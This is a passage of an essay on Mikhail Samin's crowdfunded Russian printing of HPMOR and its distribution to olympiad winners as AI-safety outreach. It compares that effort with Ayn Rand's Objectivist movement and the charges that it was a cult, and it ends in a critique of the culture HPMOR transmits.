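Mikhail Samin organised a far larger printing of HPMOR, in Russian, with about 200 helpers and no money from effective altruist funds. Samin says the printing had no connection with the 2019 grant. He had once led Russia's Pastafarian Church, a parody religion, and had already published *The Gospel of the Flying Spaghetti Monster* in Russian.

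Samin opened a crowdfunding campaign on 17 July 2018 to raise 1.086 million roubles (about $17,000) and print 1,000 copies in three hardback volumes. He reached that sum within 30 hours. By the end of September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million roubles (about $175,000). This was a record for Russian crowdfunding until a campaign to translate the board game *Gloomhaven* passed it a day later. Samin printed 21,000 sets, and Yudkowsky wrote an introduction for the edition.

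The campaign raised about 540 roubles ($8) for every set Samin printed, while Yagudin had budgeted about $43 a set for his much smaller run. The low price left Samin with thousands of spare books, and he is still looking for people to give them to.

### Books that nobody may sell

Eksmo, a Russian publisher, asked for permission to publish HPMOR commercially, but J. K. Rowling and her agents refused, so Samin's edition had to be non-commercial. He promised to spend at least as much on printing and delivery as the campaign raised. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny's organisation helped to audit the campaign and check that it kept this promise.

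Russian courts do punish people who print Harry Potter for profit. Patentica's *$250000 fine for counterfeiting Harry Potter books* reports that a court fined a man from Kurgan about 22.4 million roubles and gave him a suspended prison sentence for producing and selling 43,620 unauthorised copies of Rowling's novels between December 2018 and April 2021. Samin's position is different because he printed a fan's text rather than Rowling's and takes no profit, but he would lose the second defence if he began charging for the leftover sets.

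Samin cannot legally sell the books, so he can't clear extra stock by cutting the price. He can only look for people who want them and whose interest seems worth the postage. When he defended the project on the EA Forum, he said he would rather give the sets to olympiad winners than sell them and donate the money, even if selling were legal.

### Where the sets went

About 11,000 sets went to the campaign's backers. Samin had also promised some to school and university students who won olympiads, and his team began posting these in December 2022. Winners fill in a form and receive the books by courier in a few days, or by post in a few weeks if they live abroad, according to prog.world's *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, a translation of the team's announcement. When it was published, the team had delivered about 550 sets and had another hundred on the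 way. Samin accepts winners of Russian and international contests in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. More than 60 recipients had won medals at the IMO or the IOI, the international olympiad in informatics.

| Date | Sets sent to olympiad winners | Sets sent to libraries | Sets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks of the mailing | 400 | not stated | 8,000 to 9,000 |
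| August 2024 | 1,400 | over 1,000 | over 7,000 |
| January 2025 | about 1,500 | 2,126 | 6,000 |
| May 2026 | not stated | not stated | 5,500 |

In January 2025 Samin said he had given out around 15,000 copies. This roughly matches the separate counts, which come to about 14,600 for backers, libraries and olympiad winners, plus hundreds more for students of computer science and machine learning.

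The stock then fell by only about 500 sets in sixteen months. At that pace, it would run out in 2041. Samin has asked several times for ways to distribute the books, and readers have suggested chess tournaments, medical students (because of the story's anti-death theme) and hotel bedside tables. Another reader objected to leaving copies everywhere, since students might care less about winning a book they had already seen in a hotel. In one of the better schemes, a volunteer wrote a computer security puzzle for students who had reached the final of a national cybersecurity olympiad without winning, and those who solved it got the books.

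Delivery costs the team about $5 a set on average. Early in the mailing, Samin said it cost $5 to $10 within Russia and $40 to $100 abroad. The crowdfunded money ran out, and by January 2025 the team had spent about 2.2 million roubles of its own. Posting the remaining 5,500 sets at $5 each would cost $27,500, almost exactly Yagudin's whole budget.

The team spent some of its own money on two non-fiction books that winners could request along with HPMOR. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about keeping advanced AI under human control. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, covers threats to humanity's survival, including AI. About 250 of the first 400 winners asked for Russell's book. Because it was free, the requests may not show much interest in AI, but a student who receives the book can see that the people giving it care about the subject.

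### The law on LGBT content

Samin had planned to hold back most of the sets until he could translate and print the career guide by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, and send it in the same parcel. Then, late in 2022, a Russian law restricting references to LGBT people in books came into force. Samin couldn't tell whether HPMOR broke it, so he decided to hand out as many sets as possible while he still could. The parcels went out without the guide, and students had to get the careers advice later by email.

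His worry was reasonable. In July 2024 Russia's media regulator blocked Ficbook, the largest Russian-language fan fiction archive, and the site then announced that it would remove stories with gay and bisexual characters, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Written out* (2024). Harry Potter has also met opposition in Russia for other reasons. Mykhailo Beliavskyi's *Book Review* of Eliot Borenstein's study *The Politics of Fantasy* describes how the state and the Orthodox Church came to treat Western fantasy as a threat to traditional values, and mentions *Kids vs. Wizards*, a patriotic 2016 cartoon that both sponsored. Samin thought that the government-appointed heads of some specialist schools might object to HPMOR if they opened it, though he doubted they would. He was still sending out sets in May 2026.

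### From the parcel to a career

A few weeks into the mailing, Samin set out his theory of change, the steps by which he expected the project to produce results. In this account, a gifted student reads HPMOR, lends it to friends and picks up some of its outlook, including the idea that a capable person should try to improve the world. The team then emails the student about 80,000 Hours and about problems such as AI. The student starts taking part in effective altruism and eventually works on whichever problem seems most important.

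Samin doesn't expect the story to teach anyone much about AI. He thinks it can supply an occasional helpful comparison, such as the magic mirror, but that it mainly makes people with this background act on the wish to save the world. The emails therefore have to introduce AI, unless the student has asked for Russell's or Ord's book. Samin prefers sending sets to individual students over stocking school libraries because a student who fills in the form leaves an address for the emails.

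He also hoped that if enough future Russian machine learning researchers knew the story, some might be easier to persuade not to build something dangerous. He considered giving hundreds of sets to graduates of a machine learning course at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading Russian training programme, partly so that people familiar with the alignment problem could help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race.

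On 23 January 2025 Samin wrote, in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, that his team could contact 1,500 current and former students but that nobody was doing so. The team had once emailed some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, and a couple of them became fellows. He had no time to do more, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. The war had also removed much of the local community that the emails were meant to lead students to. Most organisers of effective altruism city groups had left the country, he knew of no university groups, and the people who remained mostly talked online. In May 2026 he was still asking for ideas about what to do with the contacts.

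The missing work was small compared with what the team had already done. Samin suggested going through the IMO and IOI medallists by hand, sending the promising ones a short summary of the danger from AI and offering them a call. Half-hour calls with 60 medallists would take 30 hours. He thought this would be a slightly better use of time than technical alignment research for most researchers who knew the subject and spoke Russian. No one appears to have acted on his suggestion. Perhaps very few people met his conditions, which included good judgement and fluent Russian, or perhaps the people who met them thought the calls were less valuable than he did.

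One commenter said the plan strongly resembled a "cult tactic" because it picked out valuable people and tried to get them to help the movement. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably humanity's most important problem and to be able to work on it if they decided they should. Unlike the medallists in Kyiv, these students had asked for the book, which is a real safeguard. But giving an address to a courier does not clearly amount to agreeing to be approached about a career, so such an approach would be fair only if the form had mentioned it.

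### Two medallists and a sweeping claim

Samin told the same forum that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety had come to it because of HPMOR, though he called the evidence anecdotal. Early in the mailing, he had claimed only that most Russian effective altruists had got involved after reading HPMOR and then the Sequences.

He is well placed to know many of these people, but those who loved the story have the most reason to talk to him, as with the students who confide in Scott Alexander. The claim would be easy to test, since the group is probably small enough to list and ask every member.

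Even if Samin is right about the share of researchers who had read HPMOR, the case for posting more books depends on how many readers become researchers. To take invented figures, if 50 people of Russian origin work on AI safety, all of them came to it through the story, and 100,000 Russians have read it, then one reader in 2,000 went into the field. If all 1,500 olympiad winners read their sets and followed at the same rate, the expected number of new researchers would be 0.75. Samin would answer that olympiad winners are far more likely than other readers to end up in research. That may well be true, but the anecdote doesn't show how much more likely they are.

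Timing is another problem. When Samin was already crediting the story with producing most Russian effective altruists, the mailing to olympiad winners was only weeks old. Those effective altruists had found HPMOR online, heard of it from friends or paid for a set themselves. Their histories are evidence about people who sought the story out. A student who requests it as a prize falls somewhere between them and a student who is handed a copy.

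Two IMO medallists commented on the plan and disagreed. One, who had gone into AI safety "partially" because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, called the plan "extremely reasonable". The other didn't think olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the story to potential alignment researchers. The first comment is stronger evidence of an effect because it reports the writer's own experience, although other causes may have contributed and the reading took place years before Samin printed anything. The second is an opinion about the plan, but it shows that at least one person from the target group, who knows the effective altruism movement well enough to post on its forum, finds the idea unconvincing.

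Samin also mentioned an IOI gold medallist who had written to him a couple of days earlier while taking ARENA, a technical alignment course. This was the kind of result he was hoping for, but he didn't say whether the medallist had received one of his sets.

### The ratings of May 2026

Samin published the ratings, in which over half of the winners gave the book ten out of ten, in a May 2026 post. He had given the chatbot Claude access to the team's data and asked it to make a page presenting them, with a warning that some details other than the data might be wrong.

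He doesn't say in his short post how many winners rated the book or how the team asked them, and the result depends heavily on both. If all of the roughly 1,500 recipients answered, more than 750 thought the story was as good as a book can be. If only a tenth answered, about 75 people, or 5% of recipients, told the team this, and the team has no ratings from those who didn't answer.

The people who answered are unlikely to be typical. Everyone had requested the book, often after reading praise of it from science writers and literary critics, and some had already read the story and wanted it on paper. Winners who gave up early had less reason to rate it, and those who disliked it may have been reluctant to tell the people who had just sent them three free hardbacks. The ratings are good evidence that many winners enjoyed the story, and so that the first step in Samin's chain can work. He could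 make them far more informative by publishing how many winners he asked and how many replied, and by separating out the ratings from those who had read the story before applying.

### What a follow-up would have to measure

A follow-up study could first ask winners whether they had read HPMOR before they applied, how much of the printed set they read, and whether they lent it to anyone. It should then record what they are doing now, counting work on making AI safe separately from work on making it more powerful, because a mathematician whom the story excites about AI might do either. The study should also ask whether the books or the emails put anyone off. Many people won't reply, but olympiads publish the names of their winners, so a researcher could look up the later careers of those who don't.

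Because winners chose whether to request the book, comparing those who did with those who didn't would be misleading. The team could make a better comparison using the neglected contact list, by emailing a random half of the 1,500 about AI safety now and the other half a year later. Any difference between the halves during that year would be due to the emails. This would test the step that Samin never got to try, but it wouldn't show the book's effect, because both halves have the book.

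Careers in AI safety are too rare to be the only measure. If 1% of these winners would go into the field anyway and the emails doubled that, the study would find about 7 people in the half that got no email and 15 in the half that did. Chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly one time in ten. Earlier steps, such as taking a course on AI safety or speaking to someone in the field, are more common. If 5% of the winners who got no email took one of those two steps during the year, and 10% of those who got one did, the counts would be about 38 and 75, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that size.

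To test the book itself, the team would have to make some applicants wait. It could send sets to a random half of new applicants at once and to the others after a year, and ask both halves the same questions just before the second parcels went out. Those waiting could still read the story free online, so the study would measure the effect of sending a printed copy. At about 30 sets a month, enrolling 1,500 people would take more than four years.

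## Ayn Rand's novels and the Objectivist movement

Half a century before HPMOR, Ayn Rand built a movement among readers of her novels. She was born in Russia in 1905, lived through the Bolshevik revolution and moved to the United States at 21. *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) made her famous, and some of their readers went on to attend lectures across North America on her philosophy, Objectivism.

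Before *Atlas Shrugged* came out, a salesman at Ayn Rand's publisher asked her to sum up her philosophy while standing on one foot. Michael Shermer tells the story in his 1993 *Skeptic* article, *The Unlikeliest Cult in History*. She named objective reality, reason, self-interest and capitalism. In other words, the world exists whatever anyone thinks of it, reason is the only way to know it, people should live for their own sake, and a completely free market is the only system that lets them.

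Rand's defense of self-interest is the part of her philosophy that shocks people. She meant that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others. She did not mean that people should cheat or rob one another, since she thought nobody may use force first. Jennifer Burns, a Stanford historian who wrote the Rand biography *Goddess of the Market* (2009), explains why Rand cared so much about this in a passage that a listener copied onto the page for EconTalk's *Jennifer Burns on Ayn Rand and the Goddess of the Market* (2017). Rand called Christian morals the "kindergarten of Communism". On this view, someone who already agrees that living for others is right has no answer to a ruler who claims to act for others.

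### How the novels teach

In *The Fountainhead*, the architect Howard Roark would rather work in a quarry than design buildings he doesn't believe in. His classmate Peter Keating gives clients whatever they want, becomes rich and ends up with no opinions of his own. The critic Ellsworth Toohey preaches selflessness because people who have given up their own judgement are easy to rule. Roark blows up a housing project after other people alter his design for it. He defends himself in court with a speech about the rights of the creator, and the jury acquits him.

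*Atlas Shrugged* applies the same contrast to a whole economy. Dagny Taggart runs a railway and Hank Rearden has invented a new metal, while politicians and rival businessmen invoke public need to take what the two produce. John Galt, the inventor of a cheap source of energy, persuades the country's most capable people to go on strike. As industry collapses, he explains why in a radio speech about 60 pages long.

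Rand sets out her doctrine in full in *Atlas Shrugged*, whereas Yudkowsky only hints at AI risk in HPMOR. She also makes the doctrine come true in the story. Shortly before a train's passengers suffocate in a tunnel, she goes through the carriages describing what she sees as their mistaken opinions. Yudkowsky's complaint about generalising from fictional evidence applies here, because Rand decided what her villains' policies would lead to.

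Rand also wrote a young convert into *Atlas Shrugged*. *Radicals for Capitalism*, Andrina Tran's Berkeley history thesis on Rand's young followers, opens with him. It describes the "Wet Nurse" as a government man fresh from college who believes in no absolutes. He changes over months around Rearden. Thugs shoot him and leave him on a slag heap, and he crawls up a ravine to warn Rearden that the government means to destroy him. Rearden calls him by his real name, Tony, for the first time. After the boy dies, Rearden wants to kill the teachers who left him defenceless more than he wants to kill the gunman.

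Tony takes up fewer than ten of the novel's 1,168 pages, but Tran points out that he is its only visibly young character and the only one who moves from the wrong side to the right one. Rand expected most of her "New Intellectuals" to be young, and Tony gives them an example to follow. He is won over by a man he admires, whereas Draco Malfoy gives up the beliefs he was raised with after counting wizards, a calculation that readers can repeat.

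### From reader to student

Neither novel was an immediate critical success. Shermer says that *The Fountainhead* had a first printing of 7,500 copies and spread by word of mouth, with half a million copies in circulation by 1950. According to Tran, *Atlas Shrugged* sold 125,000 copies within a year and drew many letters from young admirers.

One earlier admirer, Nathaniel Branden, became the movement's organiser. He was a Canadian psychology student who had loved *The Fountainhead* and met Rand around 1950. According to Burns, in an interview quoted by Econlib (2017), Branden told Rand that she had a fan base, that people wanted to learn about her ideas, and that he was going to start a school. His lectures began in New York in early 1958 and grew into the Nathaniel Branden Institute (NBI).

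The institute recruited directly from Rand's readers. Tran describes how Rand and Branden turned the fan mail into a mailing list in 1959, advertised in the Sunday *New York Times* and slipped postcards into copies of the novels. By the end of 1961 the list had more than 10,000 names. In January 1962 Rand and Branden used it to launch the four-page *Objectivist Newsletter*, which later became a magazine, *The Objectivist*.

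People outside New York could hear the lectures on tape, played to a group by a local representative. The course began with "The Role of Philosophy" and "What Is Reason?", according to The Atlas Society's *Nathaniel Branden Lecture Series*, which offers the recordings for download. Reason's *Break Free* (1971) says that the institute offered courses in more than eighty cities in the United States, Canada and elsewhere, but that figure doesn't show how many people took them. Shermer mentions hundreds attending classes and Ayn Rand clubs at hundreds of colleges, and Tran says that enrolment rose steeply every year, but a total would have to come from the institute's own records.

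A Newsweek reporter attended a three-hour lecture by Branden in 1961, after which Rand appeared in person. A 22-year-old self-employed investment counsellor in the audience told the reporter that Rand's books "are so good that most people should not be allowed to read them".

### The break of 1968

Shermer takes his account of the break mainly from a biography of Rand by Branden's former wife, Barbara. In the 1950s Rand and Branden, who was 25 years younger, began an affair. They told their spouses, who agreed to it, and kept it from everyone else. In 1968 Rand learned that Branden was in love with another woman and had been seeing her secretly.

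Rand denounced both Brandens in a six-page letter in *The Objectivist*. She accused Nathaniel Branden of behaving irrationally and violating Objectivist morality, but did not mention that he had been her lover. The institute's associate lecturers signed a condemnation of their own, apparently without knowing what had happened. Most people who wrote in sided with Rand. The institute closed, ending its lectures, its tape distribution and its network of representatives.

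Her followers, who had spent up to ten years learning to accept nothing without reasons, had to choose between the movement's two leaders while one of them withheld the most important fact. Many of the younger followers went into libertarian politics, which Rand condemned as plagiarizing her ideas. Her novels had led readers to a cause she disowned, much as HPMOR led some of its readers to AI companies that Yudkowsky wants to stop.

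### Novels for schools and universities

Rand died in 1982 and left her whole estate to Leonard Peikoff, her most faithful student, according to *In the Ayn Rand Archive* (Burns, 2017). The Ayn Rand Institute, which Peikoff helped set up in 1985, resumed the search for young readers. It runs essay contests on the novels with cash prizes and sends teachers free class sets. By its own account, it has given away millions of copies.

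An essay contest has an advantage over the HPMOR prizes in Kyiv because students have to read at least some of the novel to enter, and the entry form gives the organisers their names and addresses. But the number of copies posted or essays received measures only the organisers' effort. Teachers may ask for a set of *Anthem* because it is free and is Rand's shortest novel, and students may write whatever they think the judges want to hear. To find out whether the books changed anybody's mind, the institute would have to question students at schools that received them and at similar schools still waiting, preferably some years later.

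The charitable foundation of BB&T, a North Carolina bank whose chief executive John Allison admired Rand, gave grants for teaching and research on capitalism to universities that agreed to teach *Atlas Shrugged*. Some professors objected that a donor was choosing the reading list. A defender could reply that students read Marx without becoming Marxists, and that a lecturer who has to teach the novel may also assign its critics. A university course leaves more room for doubt than a taped lecture hosted by a loyal representative. But the grants still gave the novel an advantage over other books, because it got a place on the course without any academic having judged that it deserved one.

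Sales of *Atlas Shrugged* have grown enormously since the movement's heyday, according to averages in the Atlas Society's *Ayn Rand's Atlas Shrugged Places in the Top 20*.

| Decade | Copies sold per year |
|---|---|
| 1980s | 74,000 |
| 1990s | 95,300 |
| 2000s | 167,098 |
| 2010s | 303,523 |

These add up to about six million of the roughly ten million copies the Ayn Rand Institute counts in total. More than half of the novel's sales therefore came at least a dozen years after the lectures stopped. If the publisher counts the sets that go to schools as sales, the free-book programme accounts for part of the rise. The financial crisis also increased sales, which jumped in 2009 when bailouts and nationalisations reminded people of the plot.

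### Second only to the Bible

Admirers often say that *Atlas Shrugged* came second to the Bible in a survey of influential books, and the Atlas Society repeats the claim. The survey took place in 1991, when the Book-of-the-Month Club and the Library of Congress's Center for the Book asked club members which book had most influenced their lives. *How Influential Is Atlas Shrugged?*, an article on Libertarianism.org, reconstructs the figures from newspaper reports of the time because its author could not find the original questions or data.

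| Stage of the survey | People |
|---|---|
| Members who received a questionnaire | 5,000 |
| Members who completed it | 2,032 |
| Members who named a book or books | 778 |
| Named the Bible | 166 |
| Named *Atlas Shrugged* | 17 |

About 2% of the members who named anything chose *Atlas Shrugged*, and nearly ten times as many chose the Bible. With a count as small as 17, chance alone could easily have produced 10 or 25 in another sample of the same size. The members were answering a question about their own lives, though some people have come to read the result as a ranking of the most influential books in history. M. Scott Peck's self-help book *The Road Less Traveled* came third, and as the article remarks, nobody thinks it the third most influential book in history.

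That sample was at least random, whereas other results that fans cite come from polls that anyone could join. In 1998 the Modern Library's editorial board left Rand off its list of the hundred best novels of the century, while visitors to its website put *Atlas Shrugged* first and *The Fountainhead* second. Rand took four of the first eight places in that poll, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, took three of the first ten. Both writers had followers willing to vote. *The Fountainhead* also came first in a survey on the Library of Congress's website (Library of Congress, 2016). Results like these show that Rand has devoted readers.

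The evidence for Rand's influence on politics is mostly testimony. In Cato Unbound's *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (2010), a philosopher recalls discovering her work at about 15 and says she set him on the path to his career. He now disagrees with her on many details but is still a libertarian. Shermer says she has probably influenced him more than any other author. Burns calls her work "a gateway drug to life on the right", and Tran uses the phrase to argue against those who dismiss Rand as a passing teenage enthusiasm. Econlib's writer, however, thinks Rand mattered much more to libertarians than to conservatives.

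Rand's novels clearly made some people libertarians, since so many say this happened to them. The number is hard to estimate, as it is for HPMOR and AI safety, because teenagers who enjoy long novels about heroic industrialists may already have been heading that way. A poll of committed libertarians can show that they admire Rand, but it leaves out people who read her at 15 and outgrew her, and those she permanently put off the free market.

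### The charge that it was a cult

Journalists called the movement a cult while it was still growing. Burns's *Ayn Rand's Long Journey to the Heart of American Politics* mentions a Life magazine writer who visited and reached that conclusion. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who had briefly belonged to Rand's circle, argued the same in detail in *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972).

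Rothbard argues that the Objectivist movement had two creeds. People were attracted by the public creed, which was to think for themselves, and once inside they learned that Rand was the greatest person who had ever lived and so was right about practically everything. He says that virtually every member came in through *Atlas Shrugged* and that leaders urged members to keep rereading it (one had read it 35 times). Members were also, he says, supposed to ask themselves what John Galt would have done.

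His essay explains how a doctrine of reason could keep people obedient. Objectivists were supposed to be the most rational people one could meet, so a member who wanted to be rational ought to want to spend his evenings with them. If he found them unbearable, his dislike showed that he was in error, because Rand taught that emotions result from ideas and that bad emotions result from mistaken ones. He could hide his dislike or confess it, and confession meant therapy with an Objectivist therapist. A member's unhappiness could thus count against him but never against the group. The man with the invisible dragon, in the story Harry tells Draco, protects his belief in much the same way, by having an excuse ready for every result.

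Rothbard was not a neutral observer. His own departure was bitter, and Branden had accused him of plagiarism, as he recounted in *My Break With Branden and the Rand Cult* (Rothbard 1989). He took much of his framework from a book about how the Communist Party trained its members, and several of his best anecdotes came from unnamed friends. The essay circulated privately for years before the magazine *Liberty* first published it in 1987, according to the introduction to a reprint of one of his earlier articles (Rothbard 1971).

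Objectivists have suspected that he invented the picture out of spite. That is unlikely, because he wrote to a friend about the same rigid conformity in December 1957, before the accusation. Econlib (2010) quotes Anne Heller's biography of Rand, in which Branden also admits that "there was very little psychological privacy in those days". Branden was therapist to many of the people he denounced, and sometimes used what they had told him in sessions. The Econlib writer adds that everything in Heller's account matched what he saw at an official Objectivist seminar in 1989, the year Peikoff's side expelled the philosopher David Kelley, who wanted Objectivism to remain open to revision. Rand had died seven years earlier, so her temper can't be the whole explanation.

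Shermer blames the belief in certainty. People who think reason yields final truth, including moral truth, conclude that anyone who disagrees has reasoned badly, and that anyone who won't be corrected is a bad person who has to leave. He lists nine marks of a cult, including veneration of the leader, hidden agendas and absolute morality, and finds them all in Rand's circle, though he concedes that "exploitation" may be too strong a word for the affair. The list is loose enough to fit many political parties and university departments, and Shermer himself says that some scientific schools would qualify.

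Rand denied that she led a cult, saying, "My following is not a cult. I am not a cult figure." After both Brandens had left the movement, Barbara Branden thought it had many of the trappings of a cult but that what attracted people was the opposite of religious worship. Nathaniel Branden denied that it was a cult in the dictionary sense but admitted that it had "a cultish aspect".

James Valliant, a later defender of Rand who read her private journals, blames Branden. According to a LessWrong reader's summary of his book, Branden screened her guests and letters without her knowledge, encouraged the atmosphere of devotion and deceived her throughout. Much of the standard story does come from two people whom Rand had thrown out. But Valliant's defence is about who was at fault, and knowing that Branden was responsible would not have made a student in 1965 less afraid to say that he preferred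 Bach to Rachmaninoff.

In *Comments on Jennifer Burns's Goddess of the Market*, the psychologist Edwin Locke, an Objectivist, grants that Burns gets many of the facts of Rand's life right but calls her book "fundamentally flawed" because, in his view, it misrepresents the philosophy. His objection is fair up to a point. Rand's bad behavior does not weaken the case for free markets, and Shermer, who accepts most of Objectivism, says the same.

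The worst stories concern a small group, Rand's inner circle and the students who rented flats near hers in Manhattan. Rothbard admits that the representatives in other cities did not always manage to reproduce the New York atmosphere. Most people who bought *Atlas Shrugged* never went to a lecture and did not join a cult, whatever effect the book had on them.

### Yudkowsky on Rand

*Guardians of Ayn Rand* (Yudkowsky, 2007), written before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong or started HPMOR, begins with Shermer's article and rejects its explanation of how Objectivism became a cult. Yudkowsky argues that certainty can't be what makes a cult, because chemists are quite certain about atoms and have not formed one. He also doubts that the content of Rand's philosophy had much to do with the movement's cultishness. He thinks any cause drifts towards cultishness unless people work to prevent it.

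In Yudkowsky's account, the drift in Rand's case began with praise for her book. Her admirers competed to say nicer things, and she enjoyed it too much to stop them. She had grown up hating the power that others held over her, but it is harder to distrust one's own power, and she began to punish people who disagreed. In the break of 1968, the more moderate followers left and the most loyal stayed, so the group became more extreme even if no individual changed his mind. Yudkowsky calls this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

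That last step could be checked against subscription lists or letters, but he doesn't try. It also holds only if the moderates knew more than the rest, or were at least readier to doubt Rand when neither group had the facts. Still, unlike Shermer's theory, it explains why Rand's hold on her remaining friends tightened after 1968 although her philosophy had not changed.

Yudkowsky says that praising reason did not protect Rand's followers, because a follower who has learned to justify his beliefs by reason will find a justification for whatever the leader says. He compares praising reason to writing "Cold" on an unplugged refrigerator. He thinks Rand should have told her followers, "Study science, not just me!" Instead, the Ayn Rand Institute describes Objectivism as a closed system limited to what Rand wrote, so nobody can correct it and still be an Objectivist. Yudkowsky finds this absurd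 in people who admire skyscrapers, since builders keep surpassing the tallest one.

Kelley lost his colleagues as well as the Objectivist label, so the closed system was more than a rule about names. An Objectivist could still defend the restriction on the name, because "Objectivism" means Rand's philosophy and anyone who improves on it is free to call the result something else. A reader of the essay makes nearly the same point and proposes "Reasonablism".

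Yudkowsky is less careful about Rand herself. He faults her for not knowing the research psychologists did on biases after she wrote her novels, some of it collected in the year she died, and then says that science isn't fair. He also suggests that she wasn't very good at mathematics. A commenter answers with a passage from Barbara Branden's biography, in which Rand recalls that mathematics was her favourite subject at school and that her teacher thought it would be a crime not to pursue it. *In Defense of Ayn Rand*, a LessWrong post from 2012, asks for a more charitable portrait and accuses Yudkowsky's essay of disregarding evidence.

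### Rand's readers and Harry's

The two movements appear to have attracted people in similar ways. Each had an author who was also its leading thinker, a hero who explains the author's ideas at length, and an audience of clever young people. Admirers of each later gave the books away to students. The ratios of members to readership are also comparable. By 1961 Rand's publishers had sold at least 625,000 copies of the two novels, and her mailing list had a little over 10,000 names, or at most about 16 for every thousand copies. The estimate for HPMOR is between 3 and 17 LessWrong users for every thousand readers who kept up with it. Joining a mailing list takes less commitment than joining a forum, and copies sold are not the same as readers, so the figures show only that in both cases a very large readership produced a small movement.

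The heroes of Rand's novels and HPMOR affect readers differently. An EconTalk listener recalls that as a child he loved *Star Wars* but knew that loving Luke Skywalker didn't give him the Force. He says Rand blurs that line because her heroes are special for their philosophy, so a reader who agrees with it can feel that John Galt has invited him in. HPMOR offers some of the same flattery, since anyone who learns what positive bias is can feel cleverer than Hermione. But Galt makes no mistakes that the reader is meant to notice, while Harry is often wrong, other characters tell him so, and the author warns at the start that not everything Harry does is wise.

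The books present nearly opposite views of what people owe others. Rand's heroes withdraw their talents from a world that has no claim on them, and her villains are the people who talk about the good of humanity, whereas Harry thinks he is responsible for everybody. A movement that believes the world is in danger can readily argue that its members should make sacrifices. Rand's ethics gave the Objectivist movement no reason to ask for them, although by Rothbard's account it still got a good deal of money and unpaid work from its members.

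The largest practical difference is what readers found after finishing the fiction. Rand's readers found a newsletter that she edited and a lecture on tape. HPMOR's readers found a site where anyone could post, and where people have told Yudkowsky that his manner drives away support and that his picture of AI belongs in fiction. LessWrong's users vote on what they read, which limits this openness. *In Defense of Ayn Rand* had a score of one point, and its author couldn't understand why, while Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling had about 200. The low score may be due more to the quality of the post than to the forum. The post stayed up, and no one had to shun its author.

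Rand's essays came after her novels and explained them, whereas the Sequences came before HPMOR. The Sequences include *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, so a reader who came to them from HPMOR could find its author warning against the kind of devotion that such a novel might inspire. In the comments under the essay, one reader recommends having no fixed ideas at all, and another replies, "Except the Sequences, which are canon."

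## Criticism that a particular culture came with the ideas

Critics of HPMOR say that people who read it to learn methods of reasoning also absorbed a particular culture. In their view, readers came away ranking others by intelligence, distrusting ordinary institutions, talking in a private vocabulary, hoping to abolish death, deferring to one author and copying the social habits of a small scene in California. Some of Ayn Rand's students similarly learned to share her taste in music as well as her philosophy.

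These cultural traits do not follow from knowing how to test a hypothesis. A critic can usually find such a trait in the text, but it is much harder to show that readers got it there rather than from LessWrong, Silicon Valley or their own lives before they read HPMOR.

### Clever people and everyone else

su3su2u1 thought intelligence was the only trait the story valued, and that its characters mostly used it to manipulate one another. He called the result "nerd elitism". Harry writes Ron off as useless, and Hagrid hardly matters. Harry also divides people into real ones and NPCs, the "non-player characters" who fill the background of a game and follow a script. According to su3su2u1, Yudkowsky then makes the background characters silly enough to deserve it.

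The opening chapter, in a copy of the text posted on GitHub (2015), offers some support to both sides. Harry's adoptive mother, Petunia, tells her husband that her sister was a witch. Her husband, an Oxford professor, rolls his eyes and explains how magicians fake such things. She says she knows she can't win arguments with him and asks him to trust her. Harry tries to help by recommending a chapter of Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Later, in the garden, he tells himself "I'm better than Dad" and shouts for an owl to carry a letter to Hogwarts.

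Harry does compare himself with other people and judge himself better. But Petunia is right about magic and the professor is wrong. Harry also bases his judgment on his willingness to run a test that makes him feel stupid, which takes no special intelligence. *HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality*, a podcast that introduces two newcomers to the story, reports that its discussion of this chapter produced a "surprising level of empathy for Petunia Evans". The chapter invites that sympathy by giving her its most painful speech.

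Defenders add that Harry's contempt has bad consequences in the plot. He trusts Quirrell, the cleverest adult he knows, over duller people who care about him, and Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort. Friedman's essay *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie About A Serial Killer* (2026, according to Gwern's *‘HP:MoR surveys’ directory*) makes a related case. It answers a critique by Alexander Wales, who wrote *The Metropolitan Man* and thinks HPMOR's main plot starts very late. Friedman finds a single plot running from near the beginning, built on Harry's growth and a contest between worldviews. One section is titled "Hannibal, But With Kids!", after the fictional psychiatrist and murderer. If HPMOR is about a killer befriending a gifted child, then Harry's habit of sorting people by cleverness is the weakness that leads him to trust Quirrell. Yudkowsky would then not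 be recommending the habit, though readers could still have picked it up.

su3su2u1 thought the punishments were too light to teach anything. When McGonagall locks Harry's time machine because he misuses it, he finds another student who will send messages back in time for a small fee. He goes deep into debt to Draco's father to save Hermione, and the debt vanishes when she dies two weeks later. Voldemort then brings her back to life. A reader who enjoys looking down on the other characters can do so for more than a hundred chapters before Harry learns who Quirrell is.

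Harry's story may have flattered many of these readers, but they had learned to rank people by ability long before they read it. Schools rank students with exams, and an olympiad medallist has a certificate stating their world rank.

### Banks, courts and schools

In chapter 4, Harry asks a goblin at the wizards' bank what it would cost to have silver made into coins, and the goblin guesses about 5%. Harry sees that he could take gold coins out of the wizarding world, buy silver with them, have the bank coin it, exchange the silver coins for gold and start again.

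On his first visit to the bank, an eleven-year-old boy finds a trade that no banker had noticed and that would almost triple his money. The bank gives one gold coin for 17 silver ones. If the two coins weigh the same and gold outside is worth 50 times its weight in silver, one gold coin buys enough silver for 50 coins. The bank keeps two and a half of them, and the rest are worth about 2.8 gold coins.

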